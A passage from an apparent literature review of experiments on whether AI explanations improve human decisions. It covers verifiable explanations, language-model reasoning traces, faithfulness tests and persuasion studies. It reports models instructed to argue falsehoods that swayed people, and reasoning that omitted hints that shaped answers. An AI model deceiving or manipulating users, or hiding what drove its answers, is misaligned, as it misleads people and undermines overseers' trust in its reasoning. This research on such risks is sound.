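Many experiments have found that explanations made no difference. In *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?*, Alufaisan and colleagues (2020) asked people to predict incomes and reoffending from real records. According to the review *Explain To Decide* (2023), people were more accurate with a model's predictions than without them, but adding explanations brought no significant further gain. The cost-benefit account would also predict this result, because nobody can check from a defendant's record whether he will reoffend.

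*Are Visual Explanations Useful?* (2020) also found that explanations had little effect, in this case for a model that estimated people's ages from photographs. Some explanations highlighted areas that were obviously not faces, yet people moved about as close to the model's estimate as they did with sensible highlights, even when the estimate was inaccurate. The confidence intervals exclude large effects. Compared with no explanation, sensible explanations could have brought people at most about 1.1 years closer to the model's estimate, and random ones could have pushed them at most about 1.5 years further away. Participants rated the random highlights only slightly less reasonable than the sensible ones, at 4.71 compared with 5.37 out of 7.

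*Machine Learning Explanations to Prevent Overtrust in Fake News Detection* (Mohseni and colleagues, 2020) reports a more favourable result from a news site with an automatic fake-news detector. Explanations helped people understand the detector's limits and adjust their trust to match. However, a reader who knows that a detector is mediocre still has to work out which of its labels to reject.

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) provides the broadest evidence, a statistical summary of 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. To combine results from different tasks, it expresses each one as a difference in performance measured in standard deviations.

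| Comparison | With explanations (142 results) | Without explanations (228 results) |
|---|---|---|
| Person with AI compared with person alone | +0.62 | +0.65 |
| Person with AI compared with the better of the two alone | −0.25 | −0.21 |

On average, people did better with AI than without it, but not as well as the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. Explanations made no significant difference to either comparison. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that researchers pay less attention to explanations and more to how people and models divide the work.

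That advice may go too far. The summary mostly compares experiments that used explanations with other experiments that didn't, and these may differ in task, participants and model. A randomised comparison within one experiment is better evidence about explanations. The summary also measures overall performance, so gains when the model's advice is right can offset losses when it is wrong. It also doesn't separate explanations that make checking easy from those that don't. If only a few of the 142 results came from explanations like a highlighted route, their benefit would barely change the average.

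In the same data, results depended more strongly on whether people or the AI were better at the task. When people alone outperformed the AI, the two together beat both by 0.46 standard deviations on average. When the AI was better, the two together did worse than the AI alone by 0.54. In one set of experiments that all used the same design, people scored 81% on identifying birds, the AI scored 73%, and the two together scored 90%. On identifying fake hotel reviews, people scored 55%, the AI again scored 73%, and the two together scored only 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues think that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. This is consistent with the intensive-care physicians' rejection of most unsafe doses.

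The same researchers later repeated the analysis for generative AI in *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), using software agents to collect 1,955 results from 420 papers. This time, explanations were associated with larger improvements over people working alone (p = 0.002). The analysis was exploratory and did not correct for multiple comparisons. The improvements may also come from people deferring to a better model, as with the hotel highlights.

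### Explanations that let people verify the answer

Fok and Weld's rule for sorting these results is that an explanation helps people decide only to the extent that it lets them verify the answer. They compare a good explanation to the solution of a hard puzzle such as a maze. Finding a route may take a long search, but anyone can follow a proposed route and see whether it works. If the model does the searching and the person does the checking, together they can outperform either one alone.

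Even a poor model can be useful on these terms. In one of their examples, a person who identifies images with 80% accuracy gets help from a model that is right only 10% of the time, but whose explanations always reveal whether it is right. The person accepts the model's right answers and works alone on the rest, for an expected accuracy of

0.10 + 0.90 × 0.80 = 82%

Explanations of the same form can differ in whether they let a reader verify the system's answer. If a system answers where Albert Einstein was born by highlighting a sentence in a trusted encyclopedia that names Ulm, the reader can check the answer from that sentence alone. But if a system labels a film review positive and highlights a sentence of praise, the reader still has to read the rest of the review to check the label.

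Feature highlights can sometimes expose a bad reason, as they did with the snow behind the wolves. Fok and Weld see two limits to this. First, a model often makes a mistake for a plausible reason, and then its highlights don't reveal the mistake. Second, a model with a bad reason may be right anyway, so someone who spots the bad reason still has to solve the problem from the beginning. The hospital clinicians who saw a heatmap over a patch of weak bone had grounds to ignore the prediction, but the heatmap didn't help them decide whether the patient had pneumonia.

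All 29 experimental results in their table fit the rule. Five used explanations that allowed verification, and all five reached complementary performance. None of the other 24 did so in a way that could be attributed to the explanations. The five include results on the mazes, trivia questions and questions that people could answer from Wikipedia.

The fit is less impressive than it looks, because Fok and Weld already knew the results when they decided which explanations allowed verification. Some of their decisions are debatable. They class the written arguments for law-school questions as not allowing verification, although these questions have demonstrably right answers and a careful reader can find the flaw in a bad argument. If people had done well with the arguments, someone could have classed them as allowing verification. In a fairer test, people who don't know the results would classify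 the explanations.

The rule fits several of the experiments above. Neither a formula for an apartment's price nor charts of a defendant's features could prove the prediction correct, and neither helped. The mazes support the rule best, because the highlighted and written routes carried the same information and only the one that was quick to check reduced overreliance. Fok and Weld accept that verification is a matter of degree, so their rule and the cost-benefit account largely agree.

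The results for the meals are harder to reconcile with it. When the simulated system was wrong, it had failed to recognise the ingredient with the most carbohydrates, which was missing from the list on the screen. Participants could easily have seen the omission by comparing the list with the photograph. Half of the people without advice found the right ingredient, so many participants had the knowledge they needed. Only 8% of those who saw the advice at once found it. Evidently, people don't always check an explanation even when it is easy to check. The obstacles helped although they added nothing to the explanation, which supports the view of Buçinca and colleagues that attention matters separately.

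The rule also doesn't explain why an explanation that people can't check would hurt their performance rather than have no effect. People who saw the apartment formula did worse than people who saw only a price, and distraction or misplaced belief explains that better than the effort of checking does.

There may also be exceptions in the other direction, where explanations help people without letting them verify a prediction. *Perceived System Predictability* (2026) cites an experiment in which explanations improved people's estimates of whether a classifier had predicted stock prices correctly, although nobody could have verified the predictions at the time. Another case might be the highlights that accompanied better judgments of wrong labels on book reviews, unless that result was due to chance. Li and Yin's adjusted scores made people more accurate by steering them. None of these clearly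 produced complementary performance, so they don't refute the rule as Fok and Weld state it, but they count against the looser claim that only verifiable explanations are useful.

Fok and Weld argue that for a single decision, it hardly matters whether an explanation is faithful. If the highlighted route leads to the exit, it is correct however the system found it. An invented explanation therefore can't persuade someone to accept a wrong answer if they actually check the answer. The law students who judged the bail model couldn't rely on checking one answer, because they had to decide whether to accept the model itself and needed to know what it really used. Fok and Weld limit their argument to decisions about individual cases for much the same reason.

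### Tasks whose answers people can hardly check

Sadeghi and colleagues studied tasks in which, unlike in a maze, people have almost no way to tell whether an answer is right. They were concerned that well-meaning engineers may add explanations to make a system more trustworthy, but that a plausible explanation misleads people when the system is wrong. In their experiment, explanations led people to trust a system that answered at random and to switch to its answers more often.

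According to all the accounts in this section, such tasks are dangerous because checking is impossible, even with extra time or a bigger reward.

A study of the Eurovision Song Contest found the reverse. In *My, my, how can I resist you?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues asked people to judge whether a song had been a winner or a loser, with help from an AI's prediction. Some also saw what the researchers call bogus explanations, which sound plausible but don't reflect how the AI works. Fewer of them followed the AI than of those who saw no explanation, and participants tended to stay with their own intuitions. My guess is that most people have some opinion about a pop song, even if it is a poor guide to the votes, and a stated reason gives them something to disagree with. I can't be sure, because the two experiments differed in more than the task.

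Changing an answer also does not necessarily make it worse. The system that Sadeghi and colleagues used was right half the time, so participants whose own guesses were no better would have lost no accuracy, on average, by switching. The explanations still increased people's confidence in a system that had no information about the correct answers, and nothing in the task could have corrected that confidence.

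## What applies to language-model reasoning and what does not

Most of the older experiments used highlights, charts or short rules, because programs could not yet write a convincing argument. Large language models can write one for almost any answer, and researchers have repeated several of the older comparisons using these models. In the table, "tested" means researchers have measured the effect on people reading a language model's output, "plausible" means the evidence is indirect, and "unsupported" means none of the experiments described here can show the effect.

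| Finding from the older experiments | Status for language models |
|---|---|
| An explanation can make people accept more wrong answers | Tested: true in some tasks, usually by a modest amount |
| The wrong answer does more harm than the explanation attached to it | Tested: true for news headlines |
| Arguments for both sides protect people from wrong answers but cost them some right ones | Tested: the protection appeared twice, the cost once |
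| Evidence that is easy to check helps people reject wrong answers | Tested: true for links to sources |
| Stated trust and actual reliance can differ | Tested: true |
| People rely on a model less after seeing its mistakes | Tested: true only if someone tells them the right answers |
| Professionals also accept wrong advice | Plausible |
| People accept a biased model if its explanation omits the bias | Plausible |
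| A reason with no content makes people more accepting | Unsupported |

### What a written explanation adds to a wrong answer

In *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models*, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025) had 589 people each rate 20 news headlines from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true). An early version of this experiment is described above, with the reversed film labels. After rating each headline, participants read an AI system's verdict, which was sometimes deliberately wrong, and could change their rating. In half of the design they saw only the verdict, and in the other half they also saw an explanation by GPT-3, an early language model.

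Unlike the film study, the experiment included a group that saw false labels without explanations. A false verdict alone raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points, and an explanation raised it by another 0.32. For true headlines, a false verdict lowered belief by 1.72 points, and an explanation lowered it by another 0.72. In both cases, the verdict alone accounted for about 70% of the total effect, much as the biased predictions caused most of the harm in the chest X-ray experiment. The added effects of the explanations were statistically significant, but the analysis treated the errors in each person's 20 ratings as independent, so the evidence is probably weaker than the p-values suggest.

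The paper's full title makes the stronger claim that deceptive explanations change beliefs more than honest ones do. That comparison was not part of the registered plan, and the difference could have a simpler cause. If people start out mostly right, deceptive explanations can change their ratings more even when they are no more convincing. For example, if someone rates a false headline 2 on a scale from 1 to 5, an honest explanation can lower the rating by only one point, while a deceptive one can raise it by three.

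In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) measured separately how often people accepted right and wrong answers. Each of 308 Americans answered eight factual questions, such as whether more than two-thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil. They had help from a fictional system called Theta, which got four questions right and four wrong. ChatGPT had written the explanations, and half of the answers came with links to sources. The table shows how often people gave Theta's answer as their own.

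| Theta's answer | No explanation | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong, no links | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Wrong, with links | 68.2% | 76.9% |
| Right, no links | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Right, with links | 73.4% | 79.9% |

The increase of 4.6 points in the first row could be due to chance. Averaged over answers with and without links, however, explanations raised agreement with wrong answers from 73.2% to 79.9%, which is unlikely to be due to chance. They raised agreement with right answers by a similar amount, about 9 points. People shown highlights on hotel reviews also followed the classifier more often, whether it was right or wrong.

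The high figures for wrong answers are partly due to the choice of questions. Kim and colleagues kept only questions that fewer than half of pilot participants had answered correctly, so Theta's wrong answers often matched what people already believed. When Theta gave no links or explanations, people agreed with its wrong answers more often than with its right ones.

### Convincing explanations of false claims

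In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023), 80 online workers decided whether claims were true. Other workers had written the claims to fool readers, using facts from Wikipedia. GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, judged 78% of the claims correctly and explained its verdicts. The table groups the claims by whether GPT-3.5's explanation reached the right verdict, and uses the same grouping for people who never saw the explanation.

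| Shown with the claim | Accuracy where the explanation was right | Accuracy where it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 49% |
| Wikipedia passages | 79% | 54% |
| Explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Passages and explanation | 87% | 43% |
| Arguments for both sides | 73% | 56% |

People shown wrong explanations did worse than people with no help, scoring 35% against 49%. No group saw a verdict by itself, so this drop is the combined harm from the wrong verdict and its explanation, or A − E in the terms of the clinical experiments. Each group had only 16 people, who judged about four such claims each, and the drop is about 1.7 standard errors. The gap between people shown wrong explanations and people shown Wikipedia passages is larger and more convincing.

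Across all claims, people were about as accurate with explanations (74%) as with passages (73%). They took one minute per claim with explanations and two and a half minutes with passages. A user who judges the tool by speed and average accuracy would therefore have good reason to prefer the explanation, and would not see that its mistakes were harder to catch.

Showing both sides made people more accurate where the single explanation had been wrong, as the last row shows, but 14 points less accurate where it had been right. Since GPT-3.5 was right 78% of the time, this implies an overall accuracy of about 69%, below the 74% for people who saw one explanation. The two-sided highlights on beer reviews had the same trade-off.

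### Links and evidence on the same screen

In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, adding links to answers without explanations lowered agreement with wrong answers by 10 points and raised agreement with right ones by about 6. Explanations did not have both effects. The result for links fits the view that explanations help when they let people verify an answer. Yet 189 of the 308 participants never clicked a link. Some wrote that the mere presence of links made an answer more credible, and others that a missing link made them suspicious.

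When Theta was wrong, people who opened a link still usually answered incorrectly. They gave the right answer 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for people who had links but didn't open them. People chose whether to click, so the gap may partly reflect how careful they were.

In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) made checking easier by putting two short documents in the same window as the AI system's verdict. Their 208 participants judged eight claims, and the system's verdict was right for four and wrong for four. Some participants saw an explanation of the verdict, others an explanation of the system's uncertainty, and the rest only the verdict and a certainty score. For each claim, they chose to use the verdict or do more research.

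| Explanation | Right verdicts used | Wrong verdicts used | Opened every document |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.8% | 35.5% | 83% |
| Of the verdict | 76.1% | 39.5% | 57% |
| Of the uncertainty | 71.4% | 32.1% | 55% |

Explanations did not significantly change how often people used the verdicts. Warren and colleagues conclude that written explanations need not cause overreliance when evidence is at hand. That may be right, but the experiment was too small to rule out an effect as large as the one Kim and colleagues found. With both explanation groups combined, the true effect on how often people used wrong verdicts could plausibly be as large as about 7 points in either direction.

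The task was also more forgiving than most, because someone who suspected a wrong verdict could choose more research without working out the right answer. In early trials without a time limit, people concentrated on the documents and largely ignored the AI system, so the researchers changed the question and limited people to five minutes per claim.

The last column of the table shows that people who had an explanation opened less of the evidence, perhaps because the explanation seemed to summarise it well enough. That saves time when the summary is accurate, but a reader who skips the documents can't find out when it is inaccurate.

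### Reasoning traces and reasons written afterwards

Some newer models, called reasoning models, write out their working before they answer. This reasoning trace can run to many pages. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) tested how people respond to such traces. They gave high-school graduates eight problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam, with answers from the reasoning model DeepSeek R1. Half of the answers were wrong, and the problems were too hard for most participants to solve.

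The last column gives d′, the measure of discrimination used earlier for the reviews, calculated from the published rates. Higher values are better.

| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 0.16 |
| Full reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 0.57 |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 0.39 |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 0.44 |
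| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 0.54 |

In Palod and colleagues' experiment, people who saw the full reasoning trace accepted more right answers and no more wrong ones, and they distinguished the two about as well as people who saw arguments for both sides. These results don't support the abstract's claims that traces persuade people whether or not the answer is correct and that only two-sided arguments really help. But each group had 25 people and made only about 100 judgments of wrong answers, so any of these rates could be off by ten points, and the experiment can't establish which format is best.

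People found the one-sided argument helpful for understanding how the AI had reached its answer in 83% of cases, compared with 56.5% for the trace. But a different model had written the argument afterward, so the argument could not describe how the first model had worked. This illustrates Jacovi and Goldberg's point that human judges can assess only how plausible an explanation is.

The length of a trace may explain its low ratings. *When the Chain Breaks* (2026) reports a small study in which people looking for errors in written reasoning complained that it was long and repetitive, and that the model's corrections of its own earlier steps made the argument hard to follow. The written routes through the mazes had the same drawback.

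### Prose can introduce false facts

Highlights can only mark words that are already in the text. Written explanations have no such limit, as Sun (2026) notes in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*. A highlight on "lovely" can distract a reader from the rest of a review, but it can't add a sentence the reviewer never wrote.

One claim in the experiment by Si and colleagues was that the baseball manager Joe Torre ranked third in wins in major-league history. He ranked fifth. When the researchers asked the model to argue for the claim, it wrote that Torre ranked third "according to the evidence from Wikipedia". Nothing in that sentence looks wrong, and a reader would need to find the actual ranking to reject it.

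People seem to miss such errors easily. *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports a pilot study in which 21 people looked at advice on everyday decisions. One person noticed that a piece of advice contradicted its own sources. Six noticed that another piece broke a requirement stated in the task, which they could check without opening a source.

However, a contradiction in a written explanation can also reveal that the answer is wrong. In the question about Brazil, one explanation included the claim that the country holds more than two-thirds of South Americans, then gave its population as 213 million out of 430 million. Kim and colleagues found that people agreed with 69.7% of wrong answers whose explanations contained such contradictions, compared with 83.3% of those with consistent explanations. Only three of the 12 wrong explanations contained contradictions, and the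 researchers had not planted them, so those three questions may have been easier for other reasons. People agreed with wrong answers without any explanation 73.2% of the time, which is not reliably different from 69.7%. The contradictions may therefore have cancelled the persuasive effect of an explanation without making people more sceptical than they were with no explanation.

Two other experiments support the idea that people notice bad logic. Si and colleagues found that 40.7% of people who correctly rejected GPT-3.5's wrong explanations had relied on a contradiction in the text. Danry and colleagues found that deceptive explanations raised belief in false headlines less when the stated reason did not support the verdict. All these texts came from models that are now old. If newer models contradict themselves less often, readers will lose one of the few clues that helped them.

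### How researchers test whether written reasoning is faithful

Researchers can calculate the fidelity of a rule list because the list gives an output for every input. A prose explanation usually doesn't predict the model's output for other inputs, so its fidelity can't be calculated. Suppose a language model calls the invented book review positive and writes, "The reviewer praises the cover and the first chapter." The sentence is true, but nobody could use it to predict how the model would label the next review.

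A language model writes its own explanation, whereas LIME and SHAP are separate programs from the classifier they explain. Reasoning that a model writes before its answer can influence that answer, because the model chooses each new word based on all the text so far. But the answer can also be unaffected by the reasoning, or depend on something the reasoning omits, and each possibility needs its own test.

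Researchers test for unmentioned influences by adding a hint to a question, such as a note that a professor favours option C. When the model switches to C, they check whether its reasoning mentions the note. According to *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026), Chen and colleagues found in 2025 that reasoning models acknowledged such hints less than 20% of the time. The same paper reports that reasoning models are more faithful than ordinary ones, though still far from perfect.

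To find out whether a model uses its written reasoning, researchers insert an error into the steps and see whether the answer changes. This test is easy to get wrong, because changing the last line may measure only whether the model copies it. In an experiment in *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026), a small model answered 82% of everyday reasoning questions correctly when it received a worked solution, and 9% when it received only the question. When the solution ended by stating a different answer, the model gave that answer 76% of the time. When the researchers put an error in the step just before the end, accuracy was 83%, so the model was mostly copying the last line.

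*Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) reports that, on the hardest mathematics problems in one experiment, 31.6% of a model's correct answers came with invalid steps. A reader who finds a mistake in the steps therefore can't be sure that the answer is wrong. The paper cautions that this figure doesn't measure faithfulness, since the model might have reasoned well internally and written that reasoning down badly.

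No single score has replaced fidelity. Sun's thesis includes a method for testing faithfulness measures, because researchers can't assume they work. Readers can't reliably judge faithfulness either. Palod and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Sharma and colleagues in which people who saw one response at a time rated unfaithful explanations just as trustworthy as genuine ones.

### Asking the model questions

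A user can question a language model about its explanation, which isn't possible with a heatmap. The model's answers might expose a mistake, or they might persuade the user to accept it.

Kim and colleagues first watched 16 people use ChatGPT to answer three questions each. ChatGPT's first answer was wrong in 13 cases, and people ended up agreeing with it in nine of them. The researchers then suggested follow-up prompts, such as asking why the answer might be wrong, and had everyone try again. People kept the same final answer in 44 of 47 cases and went from wrong to right in the other three.

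Explanations also made people less inclined to ask follow-up questions. In the larger experiment, 65% of people wanted to ask one after a wrong answer with no explanation or links, compared with 28% after a wrong answer with an explanation.

In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) studied conversations in which a model tried to persuade students. The students answered 30 questions on topics such as physics and probability, then discussed five of them with GPT-4.5. In the third of four experiments, the model was right in the first four conversations for some students and wrong in all four for others. In the fifth, the model always argued for the wrong answer to a question the student had answered correctly, with 95% confidence on average. Other students saw only a one-line hint naming an answer.

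The table shows the share of students who gave up their correct answer in the fifth round.

| Advice in the first four rounds | Conversation, students told the right answers | Conversation, students not told | Hint, students told | Hint, students not told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always right | 67% | 38% | 25% | 19% |
| Always wrong | 21% | 48% | 6% | 16% |

Overall, conversations changed 42% of answers and hints changed 17%. The hints contained no reasons, so the experiment doesn't show that the chance to ask questions caused the difference. Adding a group that read a fixed argument would have separated the effect of asking questions from the effect of reading reasons.

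The effect of feedback is clearer. Students who learned the right answer after each round became wary of a model that kept being wrong, while those who did not were as easy to persuade after four wrong answers as after four right ones. This gives some support to Bansal and colleagues' suggestion that people judging book reviews, who also got feedback, had learned from a few obvious mistakes. But feedback also made a model with a good record more persuasive when it was wrong. Such a model talked 67% of students out of a correct answer, compared with 38% when they had no way of knowing its record.

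Students' opinions and behaviour did not always match. In an earlier experiment without feedback, they reported that the consistently wrong model made more mistakes than the consistently right one, yet they adopted the two models' answers about equally often (89% and 90%). The offensive-tweet experiment had shown a similar gap between questionnaire answers and behaviour, but the evidence was much weaker.

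Conversation can make people check a model's advice less carefully, even when the model isn't arguing. Zheng and colleagues had a model ask 90 people two questions about their preferences before it gave advice, and compared them with 90 people who got advice straight away. Those who answered questions spent less time reviewing the advice and accepted more of it unchanged, including advice with errors. Their general trust in the system was no higher.

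### When the model is better than its user

Bansal and colleagues deliberately matched people with a model of about the same accuracy. Language models now often do better than the people who consult them, which makes wrong advice rarer and harder to recognise. A simple calculation shows why. Take a question with two possible answers, and let a be the model's accuracy and u the person's. If their mistakes are independent, then when they disagree, the chance that the model is right is

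a(1 − u) ÷ [a(1 − u) + u(1 − a)]

The table assumes a person who is right 85% of the time, like people judging the reviews.

| Model's accuracy | Wrong answers per 1,000 | Chance the model is right when they disagree |
|---|---|---|
| 84% | 160 | 48% |
| 95% | 50 | 77% |
| 99% | 10 | 95% |

A person who disagrees with the first model has about an even chance of being right, but a person who overrides the last model based only on their own opinion would be wrong 19 times out of 20. People therefore need some other sign of error, such as a contradiction or a source that doesn't support the answer.

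Measuring overreliance as a percentage can also mislead here. Suppose people follow half of the first model's wrong answers and 90% of the last model's. Overreliance has nearly doubled, but the number of wrong answers they follow has fallen from 80 to 9 per 1,000 answers. Whether that is good enough depends on what those nine answers are about.

The experiments provide little evidence about how people use a strong model, because researchers made the models wrong far more often than a strong model would be. Theta was wrong half the time, as were the systems that Warren and colleagues and Palod and colleagues used. A model that is right 99% of the time has a 61% chance of making no mistakes in its first 50 answers, so many users would have no mistakes to learn from. They might plausibly check less as a result, but these studies can't show whether they would.

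People's own knowledge still gives them some protection against false arguments. In the first two experiments by Jones and colleagues, the first conversation was about a question the student felt sure about. The model changed the student's mind 84% of the time when it argued for the truth and 57% of the time when it argued for a falsehood. In the final conversation, about a question the student was unsure about, the model was no more persuasive when it argued for the truth. People who ask a model about things they don't know are in the same position as the unsure students.

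A strong model doesn't guarantee a good result either. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) describes a medical experiment in which members of the public had help from leading models. These participants identified relevant conditions less often than the models did alone, and no more often than people who used their ordinary resources. The first result matches the older experiments, in which people with a better model usually did worse than the model itself.

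### Who does the deceiving

In the bail and film experiments, a person decided what to hide or reverse. The same is largely true of the newer work. Danry and colleagues had GPT-3 complete the sentence "This is FALSE because..." for headlines that were true, then chose suitable explanations from several attempts. Jones and colleagues told their model to be as persuasive as possible and allowed it to state falsehoods. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) instructed models to argue with nearly 4,000 Americans for or against a conspiracy theory. The models substantially changed average belief in both directions, with no consistent advantage for the truth.

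There is good experimental evidence that language models can mislead people when told to. Readers see only the text, so the same words should be about as convincing if a model wrote them without being told to mislead. But these experiments can't show how often models would write misleading explanations uninstructed, or whether those explanations would be as persuasive as the ones researchers requested and selected.

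Readers are poor at working out why a model is wrong. After the first experiment by Jones and colleagues, students who had talked to the consistently wrong model rated two explanations for its behaviour on seven-point scales. They rated honest mistakes 5.7 and deliberate instructions to mislead 5.9. The model had been instructed to mislead, but little in a single conversation would have revealed this.

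None of these experiments is a direct equivalent of the bail study, in which law students accepted a biased model whose explanation left out race. They do show that a language model's written reasoning often leaves out what influenced its answer, and that readers can't tell. A proper test would show people the same biased decisions with reasoning that either mentioned race or left it out. The effect might be weaker or stronger than with the bail model, because the law students saw rules for every defendant, while a language model's reasoning usually concerns one case and, even if faithful, can't show how the model treats groups.

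### Empty reasons and expert readers

None of these studies included a group that could show whether an empty reason from a language model works like the one in the photocopier experiment. The closest is the comparison group in Warren and colleagues' study, which saw text that only repeated what was already on the screen, such as a sentence stating that the system had judged a claim false with 31% certainty. People still reported using this text in 34% of their decisions and rated its usefulness 4.7 out of 7, not far below the 5.1 for a real explanation of the verdict. But everyone in the experiment saw either this text or a real explanation, so we can't tell whether the repetition made people more willing to use the verdict.

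The evidence about experts is also thin. Danry and colleagues found that people who called themselves knowledgeable about a headline's topic were slightly more likely to believe false headlines after a deceptive explanation. But these people were not necessarily experts, and they rated their knowledge after first judging the headline, possibly with the explanation already in view. In the skin-disease study mentioned earlier, where a language model wrote some of the explanations, experienced physicians resisted wrong advice better than laypeople did. Professionals therefore plausibly also accept some wrong advice from language models, but within their own field they probably accept less of it than laypeople do.

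A general warning may not help users much. Blanchard and colleagues cite an experiment in which medical students used ChatGPT for diagnosis, and a notice that it "can make mistakes" did not change how they responded to its advice.

### The law-school arguments as a parallel

The closest older parallel to these studies is the law-school task, which used human-written arguments for right and wrong answers. Kim and colleagues created similar materials by asking ChatGPT why a given answer was correct, whether or not it was. Their result was also broadly the same, as explanations made people more likely to accept both right and wrong answers. In Si and colleagues' study, the model generated its own verdicts, and people again did worse when its explanation was wrong.

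Researchers have since used the same kind of question with language models. Blanchard and colleagues list an experiment by Bo and colleagues on language-model advice about law-school problems. The experiment tried remedies such as disclaimers and highlighting. Palod and colleagues report that these reduced overreliance but did not improve appropriate reliance. This agrees with the reanalysis by Guo and colleagues, who had found that people's main difficulty was choosing which answers to reject.

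The older experiment differs most from language-model reasoning in how the arguments relate to the mistakes. In that experiment, a neural network chose the answer and a person who knew the right one wrote the argument, so the network's reasons for choosing a wrong answer didn't affect how convincing the argument for it was. When a language model does both, the same misunderstanding can produce the wrong answer and the argument for it. Its mistakes may then come with unusually good arguments, because it chose the answer it could best support, or with worse ones, full of the contradictions that revealed some of ChatGPT's errors. The older design can't show which is more common.

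The human-written arguments were also at most two sentences long, similar in tone, and identical for everyone who saw the same answer, whereas a language model can write several pages, adapt them to the reader and reply to objections. Participants in the older experiment learned after each question whether they had been right. Jones and colleagues' results suggest that this feedback matters a great deal, and people who ask a language model a question they can't answer themselves often never get it.
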